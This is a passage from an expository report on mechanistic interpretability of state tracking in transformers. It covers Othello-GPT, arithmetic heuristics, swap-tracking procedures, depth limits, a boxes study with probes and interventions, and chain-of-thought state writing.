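The edits to Othello-GPT show that the network uses the board it represents, but not how it computes that board from a list of moves. To find out, researchers identify the components that matter for a task, work out what each one responds to and what it contributes, and then switch some of them off to check whether the output changes as they predicted.

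The components are mostly attention heads and neurons. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A neuron is a number that a layer computes from one token's vector. The number is high when the vector fits a certain pattern, and the layer then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the token's vector. A neuron can therefore act like an if-then rule.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

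A 2024 project to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT looked separately at how the network works out the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Which squares hold a disc is the easiest part of the board to work out. Discs never leave the board, so a square is empty unless it is one of the four central squares or appears in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the project's notes, traces this computation to attention heads in the first layer, which pass on information about which squares have been played.

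Colours are harder to compute because they keep changing. Another note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes one rule the network applies in every game. If the opponent has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single neuron in the second layer represents this rule.

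The rule is a good guess. D4 is a central square, so it always holds a disc. When a player puts a disc on A4 next to discs on B4 and C4, the move has often trapped those two against the player's own disc on D4, so B4, C4 and D4 now all belong to that player. But A4 might have been legal only because it trapped discs along a diagonal. B4 and C4 then keep their colours, and the rule can assign them the wrong ones. The 2024 project found that later layers corrected such mistakes, and that the colour a probe read for a square often switched back and forth between layers before settling.

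An exact update would check which colours the discs had before the move, but this rule doesn't. The reason may be the network's limited number of layers. Computing the colours on the previous board takes several layers, so an update that depended on them would have few layers left to compute the new board. The network computes which squares hold discs almost immediately, so a rule that needs only this information can run early and leave later layers for corrections.

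The project's best guess was that Othello-GPT works out the board by adding up many such rules, although its results didn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them. One well-understood neuron is weak evidence for a claim about the whole board, and the note on colours accordingly leaves the general claim for later verification.

The evidence about legal moves is stronger. Only about a thousand patterns of discs can make a move legal. The 2024 project found neurons for many of these patterns, mostly in the second half of the network. Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its value from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (*R*² above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced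 the values of such neurons with the trees' predictions, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were as specific as their trees suggested. For each square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8 per cent of positions where the other pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other 66 per cent of positions where the switched-off pattern made it legal, and they infer that the network has other ways to predict it.

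Some findings are mild evidence against the view that the network uses only local rules. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Maar, which found groups of components that carry changes of ownership forward from one move to later ones. These groups work globally, unlike the neuron for A4. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced the network's computation in a position where White had just played B4 and flipped the disc on C3. Attention heads combined earlier computations about the board with the latest change to represent the squares around D3. That looks more like updating a state than applying local rules, though the paper analyzes particular inputs and doesn't claim a general understanding of the network.

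These mechanisms may be parts of a single procedure. A disc always belongs to the player who last placed or flipped it, so a network that tracks when each disc was flipped can determine its colour without computing every board in order. But determining whether a move flipped a disc requires the colours at that moment. Local rules could supply a first guess, which later layers improve using better information from earlier moves. Nobody has yet shown that the whole network works this way.

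### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, but ordinary language models also seem to combine many small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer questions such as 226 − 68 in a single token, without writing out any steps.

They first located the relevant components with activation patching, copying in activations from a different calculation such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation to the last token. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, were needed for good performance.

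Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to facts about one of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. No such rule can identify 158 alone, but several can together. As an illustration, a rule for the range 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, adding a rule that the result is even leaves 16, and adding a rule that it ends in 8 leaves three. In the model, each rule adds a little to the probability of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the most total support. The two parallel estimates that researchers found when Claude added 36 and 59 work in a similar way.

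Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to one of their types of heuristic. That figure depends on categories they drew up after looking at the neurons, and on a fairly loose standard for a match. The tests in which they switched neurons off are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy, which had been 95 per cent, by an average of 29 points on calculations to which the heuristic applied, and by less on others. When the model got a calculation wrong, the relevant neurons were still present but gave the right answer less total support than in calculations it got right.

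This result concerns a single step, so it doesn't show that language models don't simulate. Suppose a text says that a shop has 226 apples, sells 68 and then receives 30 more. A model could use its bag of heuristics to get 158, hold that number, and use the heuristics again to add 30. It would then be simulating the shop in the strict sense, with a transition rule that is occasionally wrong. Whether a model uses heuristics within each step is a separate question from how it connects the steps, which can only be tested on a task with many steps.

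### Four ways to follow eight swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas chose the task of tracking objects as somebody rearranges them. Suppose Boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold an apple, a book and a clock, or ABC for short. Somebody swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 1 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and finally 1 and 2.

The sequential procedure applies each swap to the arrangement left by the one before:

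ABC → BAC → BCA → ACB → CAB → CBA → BCA → ACB → CAB

This takes eight updates, so it needs at least eight layers. It is the only one of the four procedures that simulates the boxes in the strict sense.

The associative procedure combines neighbouring swaps in pairs. In this example, every pair of swaps moves the objects one box left or right, and the object at the end goes round to the other end.

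| Level | Rearrangements computed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Left; left; right; left |
| 2 | Right (two moves left are the same as one right); no change (right and left cancel) |
| 3 | Right |

Moving ABC one box to the right gives CAB, as before, but after three levels instead of eight steps.

The parity-associative procedure first counts the swaps. An even number of swaps can produce only ABC, BCA or CAB, so after eight swaps, three of the six arrangements are possible. Pairwise combination then determines which of the three is correct.

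The parallel procedure uses the same number of layers however long the series is. For three objects, it can keep separate counts of swaps and of moves around the boxes, which together determine the arrangement. Complexity theorists believe that no such procedure exists for five objects.

All four procedures would give the same answers if carried out perfectly, so Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what probing and patching would show for each. For probing, they asked which arrangements a linear probe could read after each layer. For patching, they used two series that differed only in the first event. They ran the network on one series but, at a chosen layer, replaced the activations for all tokens up to a chosen point with those from the other series. If this no longer produces the other series' answer, information about the first event has already moved past that point. The test therefore shows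 how far the information has moved by each layer.

| Procedure | What a probe can read as layers go up | How far information about the first event travels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The arrangement after one more event per layer | One token further per layer |
| Parallel | Every arrangement, from a fixed layer onwards | To the last token within a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | The arrangements after twice as many events per layer | Twice as far per layer |
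| Parity-associative | Odd or even for every series at an early layer, then arrangements as in the associative procedure | Parity reaches the last token early, and the rest goes twice as far per layer |

### What the trained networks learned

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million series of 100 events, in which each event rearranged three or five objects. They fine-tuned language models, mostly the small Pythia-160M, to give the arrangement after every event. Some of the resulting networks fitted the associative pattern and the rest the parity-associative pattern, and the two tests always agreed on which. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel procedure.

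The length of the series already made the sequential procedure unlikely. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so at one event per layer it could follow only 12 of the 100 events, whereas seven rounds of pairwise combination are enough for 128 events. The patching results also show, as correct answers alone could not, that the networks didn't update event by event even over the first 12 events, where they had enough layers to do so.

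In the parity-associative networks, some attention heads in early layers attended mainly to events that switch the arrangement between even and odd. At about the same depth, a probe for the arrangement of three objects gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the network has narrowed the six possible arrangements to three but no further. The associative networks had no such attention heads.

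The two kinds of network also made different mistakes. Both were almost perfect up to about the length of the series they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. As the series got longer, the parity-associative networks kept getting odd or even right after they had stopped getting the arrangement right. The associative networks started getting odd or even and the arrangement wrong at the same length, and they were generally more accurate on longer series than the parity-associative networks. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on gradually longer series, the associative networks went from 25 to 50 events without difficulty, while the parity-associative ones failed.

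Which procedure a network learned depended partly on chance. Two networks that differed only in the order of their training examples sometimes learned different procedures. About half of the GPT-2 networks learned each one. Pythia usually learned the associative procedure if it had first been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if it hadn't, while the size of the network made little difference.

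Earlier training could also affect which procedure a network learned. Networks first trained to classify arrangements as odd or even then learned the parity-associative procedure. Networks that started from scratch and were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, where some rearrangements tended to occur together, always learned the associative one. Training first on completely random tokens had no effect. Two networks with the same design can therefore solve the same task in different ways, so a result from one training run may not hold for another.

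Li, Guo and Andreas caution that showing the expected pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses a given procedure. A network that lacks the sequential pattern isn't using the sequential procedure as they describe it, but one that shows the associative pattern might be doing something more complicated. Their networks were also small and fine-tuned on a single artificial task. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning larger models such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results, because size made little difference among the small ones. That is a large extrapolation, and it leaves open how models handle ordinary stories without fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues examined that question for the boxes.

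### How many updates fit into one forward pass

The results on shuffled objects fit theory about what a transformer can compute with a limited number of layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that for any system with a finite number of states and a fixed transition rule, a transformer can give the exact state after *T* events with a number of layers that grows only with log *T*. The proof uses pairwise combination.

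Many systems need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to track a coin that somebody keeps turning over. Attention can take in all the turns at once, and the next part of the layer works out whether their number is odd or even. Two layers can be enough to track a marker that moves left and right along a row of boxes with a wall at each end, for any number of moves and boxes. The network finds when the marker was last at a wall and adds up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that detect these moments in a network they had trained on the task.

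They also showed that some systems probably can't have a solution with a fixed number of layers. The smallest such system has 60 states, which are the arrangements of five objects that can be reached by an even number of swaps. A network of fixed depth and reasonable width could track the state of such a system over any number of events only if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory were false.

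*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such systems more finely. In its easiest class, facts never change once the text states them. The next class has events that set something to a given value, such as switching off a light. In harder classes, the new value of one thing depends on the present value of another, as in a swap. This ordering is consistent with Llama 3 70B scoring much better on lights than on swaps.

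A limit that applies only to arbitrarily long texts may never matter in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, therefore calculated how far a given number of layers can go. They proved that for any system with finitely many states, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers can track a series of *n* events, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers could then handle 64 events and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) These figures say what some setting of the network's weights could achieve, not what training will find.

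They also trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest series on which each depth reached 95 per cent accuracy. The results fitted the formula

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

where *d* is the number of layers. According to this formula, 12 layers are enough for about 55 events and 24 layers for about 310, so each doubling of the series needs roughly five more layers. The sequential procedure would have managed 12 and 24 events. Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, going from 128 to 1,024 numbers per token raised the limit only from about 9 to 30 events.

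A network could try to process more events by applying several in each layer, but Liu and colleagues point out that this would require enormous width unless the network used the structure of the system. The theory doesn't rule out event-by-event updating on short series.

### A parallel procedure as simulation or shortcut

People describe the same result both as a shortcut and as simulation. The title of MIT's article calls the procedures "mathematical shortcuts", but in the article Belinda Li explains that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan", meaning pairwise combination. Her paper reports finding no step-by-step simulation. Liu and colleagues use both words. They say a network "simulates" a system if it gives the right state after every event for every possible series, and that it has found a "shortcut" if it does so with far fewer layers than events.

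This is partly just a difference in terms. A shortcut heuristic, like the rule about rulers and skin lesions, gives wrong answers on some inputs, whereas the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues are exact. The associative procedure uses every event and applies the correct rule to each, though someone who hears that language models track objects by shortcuts might reasonably conclude that the models ignore some events.

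Accuracy is one reason to call the associative procedure simulation, but there are also others. The networks in the shuffling experiment had to give an arrangement after every event, so they computed all the intermediate arrangements, each at its own token. In the example with eight swaps, the procedure even uses one of these arrangements to reach the final answer, since the first four swaps combined give the arrangement after swap four. But it doesn't compute each arrangement from the one before.

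An intervention could distinguish a sequential procedure from an associative one. If researchers changed the represented arrangement after swap seven, a sequential procedure would carry the change into the arrangement after swap eight, but the associative procedure would not, because it reaches swap eight by combining the first four swaps with the last four. Changing the arrangement after swap four, at the layer where the network uses it, should still alter the associative procedure's final answer. This matters to anyone who hopes to correct a model's representation of a situation partway through a story and have the correction carry through to everything afterwards.

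Trained networks only approximate the exact procedures, which is another reason to call their methods "shortcuts". Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 systems, with series of 100 events, and their best network for each system got more than 99 per cent right. But accuracy fell when they tested networks trained on the coin on series with unusually many or few turns. The network probably counts the turns and has learned which counts are even only for counts common in its training data. Tracking which side is up would avoid this problem, because the coin has only two sides, whereas a count can reach unfamiliar values. An older kind of network, which processes events one at a time and keeps a running state, had no trouble with the same series.

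Liu and colleagues conclude that a computational shortcut, when only partly learned, can become a shortcut in the ordinary sense, an unreliable one. This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute. The associative procedure is neither simulation in the strict sense nor a shortcut heuristic, and how far to trust a network that uses it depends on how completely the network has learned it. Computing parity alone would be a heuristic, but in the parity-associative networks it is one part of a procedure that is nearly always correct at familiar lengths.

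### Whether enough local rules make a model of the game

Many of Othello-GPT's rules are unreliable on their own, which raises a different problem. A sceptic can argue that a network with thousands of rules about particular squares has no model of Othello, only a very good collection of guesses. A person, by contrast, can learn the rule for trapping discs from one sentence and apply it anywhere on the board.

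For legal moves, this objection is weaker than it looks. If the network represents the board correctly, it can find every legal move without error by checking about a thousand patterns. A complete set of neurons for those patterns would be the rule of the game, written out once for each place it can apply. The number of neurons isn't a good argument against a general rule either, because the network has to check all the squares within a single forward pass. Even an engineer who knew the rule would need to build many copies of the same check.

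The objection is stronger for changes to the board. The rule for A4 ignores the colours of the discs before the move, which matter in Othello. Other rules may make up for this, but not necessarily in every position, and the network does make mistakes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. It would stay at zero for a program that followed the rules of Othello exactly. The rise might come from local rules that leave more errors as the board fills up, but an imperfect simulator could also lose accuracy over a long game.

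Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could tell whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no pieces, or would have been legal for the other player. So the network's activations reflect more of the rules than a list of likely moves would. But a probe could get this information from a good representation of the board, regardless of how the network computed that representation.

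A better test would check whether what the network learns in one part of the board carries over to another. Researchers could train a new network on games in which no move traps discs along the line from A4 to D4, then give it positions where a move does. A network with a general rule for trapping discs should flip those discs correctly, while one that has learned a separate rule for each line should fail on that line but still play well elsewhere. Both kinds of network could represent the board and respond to edits in the same way, so the experiments that showed Othello-GPT represents the board can't distinguish between them.

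## A complete case: how models track objects in boxes

The networks for Othello and for shuffling objects were each trained on one artificial task. Tang and colleagues studied models trained on ordinary text and code, and gave them box stories in plain English without extra training. Their study combines probes, interventions and newly written stories, and shows how these methods can build on one another.

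The researchers adapted the stories from Kim and Schuster's benchmark, whose operations put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model completes. The opening says "the apple is in Box 0" instead of "Box 0 contains the apple", so the model can't answer just by copying what followed the same words earlier. Most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code. The researchers repeated parts of the work on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

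### Four hypotheses

A model could update a state event by event either from token to token as it processes the story, or from layer to layer at the last token, once the question has named a box. The study tests each possibility against an alternative.

| Hypothesis | What the model does | What probes should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Keeps the contents of all seven boxes up to date as the story goes on | The location of every object, whichever box the question names |
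| H2 | Gathers information about one box when the question names it | The contents of the named box, but not the locations of other objects |
| H3 | Applies the changes to the named box one after another in successive layers | Earlier contents of the box at earlier layers |
| H4 | Combines the changes to the named box in parallel | Earlier contents at about the same layers as the final contents, and less accurately |

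In the story from the start of this report, Box 1 holds a peach, then a peach and a watch, then a peach, a watch and an apple. Under H3, probes at successively higher layers should find these three states in that order. Under H4, the model never computes the first two states, but probes for them should still have some success because the peach is in all three.

### What the probes could read

The main probes were linear and read the activations at the final "the". The researchers tested H1 by training 100 "global" probes, one for each object in the dataset, to predict which of the seven boxes held the object or that it was "not present". They tested H2 by training 100 "local" probes to predict only whether an object was in the named box. Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given story, so the main accuracy figures count only the objects the story mentions.

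In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). The global score is roughly what we'd expect if the activations held only the number and contents of the named box. A probe could then locate about one in seven of the mentioned objects, and guessing the rest would bring its score to about 0.27.

The local score is less impressive than it looks. The named box holds only about a seventh of the mentioned objects, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right about 86 per cent of the time. The probes' "present" answers are better evidence. The probes found 63 per cent of the objects in the named box, and 57 per cent of the objects they reported as present were actually there. A box never holds more than three of the 100 objects, so random "present" answers would be right at most 3 per cent of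 the time.

The model might have kept a running account somewhere other than the final "the". The researchers tried the other tokens in the question and the full stop after the last operation, but "the" gave the best results. They also tested whether the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" encoded the contents of Box 1 up to that point. Probes there found only 29 per cent of the objects present, and only 13 per cent of their reports were correct. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51 and 15 per cent. But the researchers trained these probes only on the final layer, where a model is mainly predicting the next word. The probes could have missed a running account in the middle layers, so this test is the weakest part of the case against H1.

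To compare H3 with H4, Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each stage in the named box's history, at every layer. They used only stories for which the model had given the correct final contents. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, earlier contents did not become readable at earlier layers, which fits H4. They conclude that in this task the models gather the relevant information from the whole text in parallel when the question names a box, and don't update a state at all.

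### How the model finds an object

The researchers next traced how CodeLlama-13B finds the object in a box. They identified four groups of attention heads that work in sequence. The first group links each box number in the story to the position in the text of the object mentioned with it. The second, working at the box number in the question, attends to earlier mentions of that number and collects those positions. The third passes them to the last token, and the fourth attends to each position and copies the object's name.

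Most of this chain carries an object's place in the order of mention, not its name. To show this, the researchers took a story in which Box 1 held an apple and later received a photo. They replaced its last token's middle-layer activations with those from a second story, in which Box 1 held an orange and received a pear. The orange was the second object in that story's opening, and the pear was the first object that anyone put into a box.

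With the copied activations, the model tended to answer with the jade or the map, which occupied those places in the first story. Neither object was in Box 1 in the first story or appeared in the second. The answer makes sense only if the copied activations encoded something like "second object in the opening" and "first object put in". Copying activations from later layers instead made the model answer "orange" or "pear", so by those layers it had retrieved the names.

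### A mark that removes an object everywhere

A model that retrieves objects this way also needs a way to exclude objects that have been removed. To find it, the researchers compared how highly the model ranked the jar among possible next words in stories with and without a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". When the question was about the box that had held the jar, the removal phrase lowered the jar's rank, as it should. But a removal from a different box also lowered the removed object's rank, though by less. This happened in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tried, including some without training on code.

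They then trained probes to classify whether an object had never been in a box, was there now, or had been removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect a "remove" tag at both "jar" and "2", and detected it more accurately at "2". To find out which tag the model used, the researchers erased the information that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, even across many layers.

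So a probe can read the tag at the box number, but the model doesn't appear to use it. The model uses the tag at the object's name, which has the same effect whichever box the question is about. In effect, the model treats "Remove the jar from Box 2" as "leave out the jar".

The original benchmark could not have revealed this, because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object, and nobody removes an object from a box it isn't in. "Put" always introduces a new object, so a removed object never returns. Under these conditions, leaving a removed object out of every box always gives the right answer.

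The account of removal is incomplete. When somebody moves the apple to Box 1, the model tags it as removed and also as present in Box 1. If the removal tag fully suppressed the apple in every box, it would hide the apple in Box 1 too, so the suppression is presumably weak enough for the second tag to outweigh it. Another experiment tested whether removal, like putting, works through an object's place in the order. The model's answers changed as predicted in only about 15 per cent of trials, so it remains unclear how the removal tag lowers an object's ranking.

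### Three predicted failures

If removal works through a global tag, the model should make mistakes in stories that the benchmark leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three kinds:

- Somebody removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3, which should still contain the hat.
- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Somebody removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
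- Somebody removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag at the single most effective layer brought the object back.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Llama 3.1 70B: failures | CodeLlama-13B: failures repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
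| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The stories with two pills give the clearest evidence, because they have only one sensible reading and both models still failed on many of them. Stories in which the hat is removed from the wrong box are less clear, because they contain a mistake that a reader could reasonably take to mean that the hat is gone.

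Some of CodeLlama-13B's failures may be unrelated to the "remove" tag, because the model often leaves objects out of ordinary stories too. In one set of stories with a single "put", the first object it named was right 91 per cent of the time, but it gave the full contents of the box only 19 per cent of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the new one. But erasing the "remove" tag brought the missing pills back in almost three-quarters of the failures, and it should rarely have done so if they were ordinary omissions.

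The repair worked less well in stories where somebody had put the object back. The researchers suggest that these stories also require the model to work out which operation came last, and erasing a tag doesn't help with that. The larger model's 50 per cent means very little, because that model failed on only about three of the 300 stories.

That near absence of failures counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a tag that suppressed the peach everywhere and permanently would have hidden it in these stories too. Llama 3.1 70B must be somewhat sensitive to the order of operations, or give more weight to the later mention of the peach, which has its own mark for being present. The effect of a removal seems to spread across boxes, as the first two kinds of story show, but not to persist after somebody puts the object back.

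CodeLlama-13B therefore appears to use something close to the rule imagined earlier in this report, which leaves out any object mentioned after the word "remove". The researchers inferred the rule by looking inside the model and used it to decide which stories to write, so they didn't have to guess it or wait for rare errors. Anyone can now use those stories to test models whose activations are not public.

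### How far the result reaches

All three main models date from 2023 or 2024 and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Most of the experiments gave them no worked examples, which made the task much harder. Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact contents of the named box, when one operation had affected it, 29 per cent of the time without examples but 91 per cent after an instruction and two examples. Examples may also change how a model does the task. In CodeLlama-13B without examples, a removal tended to affect objects in nearby boxes more than those in distant ones, but this pattern largely disappeared with two examples. A model that does the task well may therefore use a different procedure from the one in this study.

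Linear probes can also miss a state that the model represents, as they did with Othello-GPT's board until researchers changed the labels. Something similar could have happened here, since CodeLlama-13B identifies objects by the order in which the story mentions them. It could keep a running record such as "third object, Box 5", which a probe for the book's location would miss because the book is the third object in only some stories. Probes for the location of the first, second or third object would test this.

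The result also differs from what Li, Guo and Andreas found with shuffled objects, where networks combined events in pairs over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect this is mainly because box stories name the objects in each operation. After reading "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", a model can later look up where the apple ended up, whereas a swap gives only the positions that change places, so the model has to work out what was there.

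This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways too. The networks that tracked shuffled objects had extra training that required the whole arrangement after every event. The box stories didn't require the models to represent all seven boxes before the question. Giving the same pretrained models stories that say "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1" could separate these explanations. If the names explain the difference, the models should either start combining events over layers or get many more answers wrong.

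### The same steps for a lift

The same approach could be used for other environments. In a hypothetical, untested example, a lift serves five floors and stops at the top or bottom if a command would take it further. It starts on floor 3 and is sent up 3 and then down 2. A model that updates the floor after each command would get 5 and then 3. A model that only adds the moves would get 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

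An answer of 4 would therefore suggest that the model ignored the top floor. An answer of 3 would be less informative, because the lift started on floor 3 and a model that ignored both commands would also answer 3. It is better to start the lift on floor 4, so that updating gives 3, adding gives 5, and ignoring the commands gives 4.

Even if the model answered many stories like this correctly, that wouldn't show that it updates the floor after each event, because it could combine the commands first. The table shows what the two commands do to a lift on any floor.

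| Starting floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor after "up 3" | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor after "up 3, down 2" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row is a single rule that takes the lift from floor *x* to floor min(3, *x* + 1), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. More generally, any series of commands has the same effect as

*f*(*x*) = min(*b*, max(*a*, *x* + *m*))

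which moves the lift by *m* floors and keeps the result between floors *a* and *b*. To combine this rule with a later one that has the numbers *m*′, *a*′ and *b*′, a model would add *m* and *m*′ to get the new move, and apply the later rule to *a* and *b* to get the new limits.

Suppose the next two commands are "up 1, down 3". Together they take the lift from floor *x* to min(2, max(1, *x* − 2)). Combining this with the rule for the first two commands gives floor 1 for every starting floor. A model could work this out without knowing where the lift started or computing its floor along the way.

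Any set of transition rules allows this kind of grouping in principle, but *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that it is only useful in practice if the combined steps have a compact form. For the lift, three numbers are enough to describe the combined effect of any number of commands. The lift also works like the marker between two walls that Liu and colleagues studied, so two layers can be enough to track it.

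Automata theorists have studied this system as the "elevator automaton". Maler and Pnueli, in *On the Cascaded Decomposition of Automata*, prove that no series of commands can make a set of floors change places. If two lifts follow the same commands, the one that starts lower can catch up with the other but never overtake it. Swaps can make things change places, which is part of why they are harder to track. This property puts the lift in the second-easiest class of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on tasks from that class, so correct answers about lifts would not be surprising.

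The next step would be to train linear probes to read the floor after each command, at every layer and before any question. Researchers would need stories in which the true floor differs from the sum of the moves, because otherwise a probe could succeed by reading the sum. As with shuffled objects, the layers at which successive floors become readable would help show whether the model updates the floor event by event or combines moves in pairs. If the model works out the floor only after the question, as the box models seem to do with contents, the probes should find little before then.

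An intervention like the one suggested for the eight swaps could then test whether the model uses the floor that a probe decodes. Suppose a story has eight commands, the lift is on floor 5 after the seventh, and the eighth is "down 1". Researchers could copy in activations from the end of the seventh command in another story, where the lift is on floor 3 at that point. The seventh command should be the same in both stories, so that only the floor changes. A model that updates the floor after each command should answer 2, while one that combines the first four commands with the last four should still answer 4.

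This test needs a fairly long story. With only two commands, a model that works in pairs might combine the starting floor with the first command and build on the result, just as a model that updates event by event would. The last command also matters, because "down 4" would take the lift to floor 1 from either floor, and the edit would seem to have failed whatever the model did.

An answer of 4 could mean that the model combines commands, that it gathers everything when the question comes, or that the edit failed. To find positive evidence that the model combines commands, researchers could look for activations that represent the joint effect of the last four commands. They could then replace these with activations for a different joint effect and check whether the answer changes to match.

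The researchers could use whatever procedure this uncovered to predict mistakes, as with the two pills. For instance, they might find that the model uses the same mark for "stopped at the top" whichever lift stopped. Stories with one lift could never reveal this, but in a story with two, sending Lift A to the top should make the model go wrong about Lift B, and erasing the mark should correct the mistake.

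## Simulation written out in the reasoning text

The models in the boxes study had to name a box's contents without writing anything first. Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer, and this text often includes intermediate states. In the lift story, where floor 5 is the top floor, a model might write "floor 4, up 3, stops at floor 5, then down 2, so floor 3" before answering 3. The model could then be simulating the lift over the course of the text, even if no single forward pass simulates more than one step.

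### Why written states remove the depth limit

A model that updates a state layer by layer within one forward pass runs out of layers. But once it has written "floor 5", those words enter the bottom layer of the next pass, and the next update can use every layer again. Each pass only has to read the last written state, find the next event in the story, and apply the transition rule once. A story with 500 events therefore needs about 500 written states, but no more layers than a story with one event.

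If a model works this way, the model and its text together simulate the lift in the strict sense, because the text holds the state and the network applies the transition rule. But a model can also write correct states that don't affect its answer. It might find the final floor in another way and write the steps only because people's explanations contain them, much as Claude's explanation described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers differently.

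### A network that writes one of sixty states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied this on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. The easiest resembles a 60-position dial that each event turns by some amount. The hardest uses the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The third combines a five-position dial with arrangements of four objects.

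The researchers trained small single-layer networks from scratch on series of up to 100 events. One transformer read all the events, then wrote out the state after each one. An ordinary transformer instead labeled each event directly with the resulting state, without reading back its earlier labels. The transformer that wrote out the states learned all three tasks at every length, while the ordinary one failed on longer series. A deeper transformer would have handled longer series without writing out the states, so the comparison shows what writing adds at a fixed depth.

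Another version of the network, which could produce "pause" tokens that allow extra computation but carry no content, also failed on longer series. This makes sense, because a pause token passes through the same layers as any other token and doesn't feed a finished result back into the bottom layer. Pause tokens therefore let a network compute more in parallel but don't let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

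To test for shortcuts based on patterns in the events, Zhang and colleagues divided the possible events into groups. For the dial, one group contained turns of fewer than 30 positions and the other contained the rest. Each training series used events from only one group, while the test series mixed them. The network that wrote out the states still made no errors. Its training data included every combination of event and previous state, so it could have learned a table of 3,600 transitions. Such a table is still a transition rule, because using it requires the previous state.

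### The components that compute the next state

The researchers then trained a 12-layer network on the same kind of task and used activation patching to find the components that mattered. Attention heads move information about the next event to the token for the last written state. Neurons in the last few layers, mainly the final one, then raise the probability of the correct next state.

Of the 3,600 combinations of event and previous state, 60 lead to each next state. Zhang and colleagues compared these with the 60 combinations that activated each neuron most. They assigned 90 per cent of the final layer's neurons to a particular state, using a loose standard for a match. About 15.5 per cent of the neurons matched a state's 60 combinations perfectly.

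They also measured whether the network activated the same neurons for different series that led to the same state, and different neurons for series that led to different states. The average score was 0.991 out of 1, and they conclude that the network has recovered the whole system of states and transitions. The score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the next state is also the next word the network has to write. Neurons near the output that only promote the right word would also score well, however the network chose that word. Experiments that changed the written states are more informative, because they test which inputs the network uses.

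### Testing whether the written states matter

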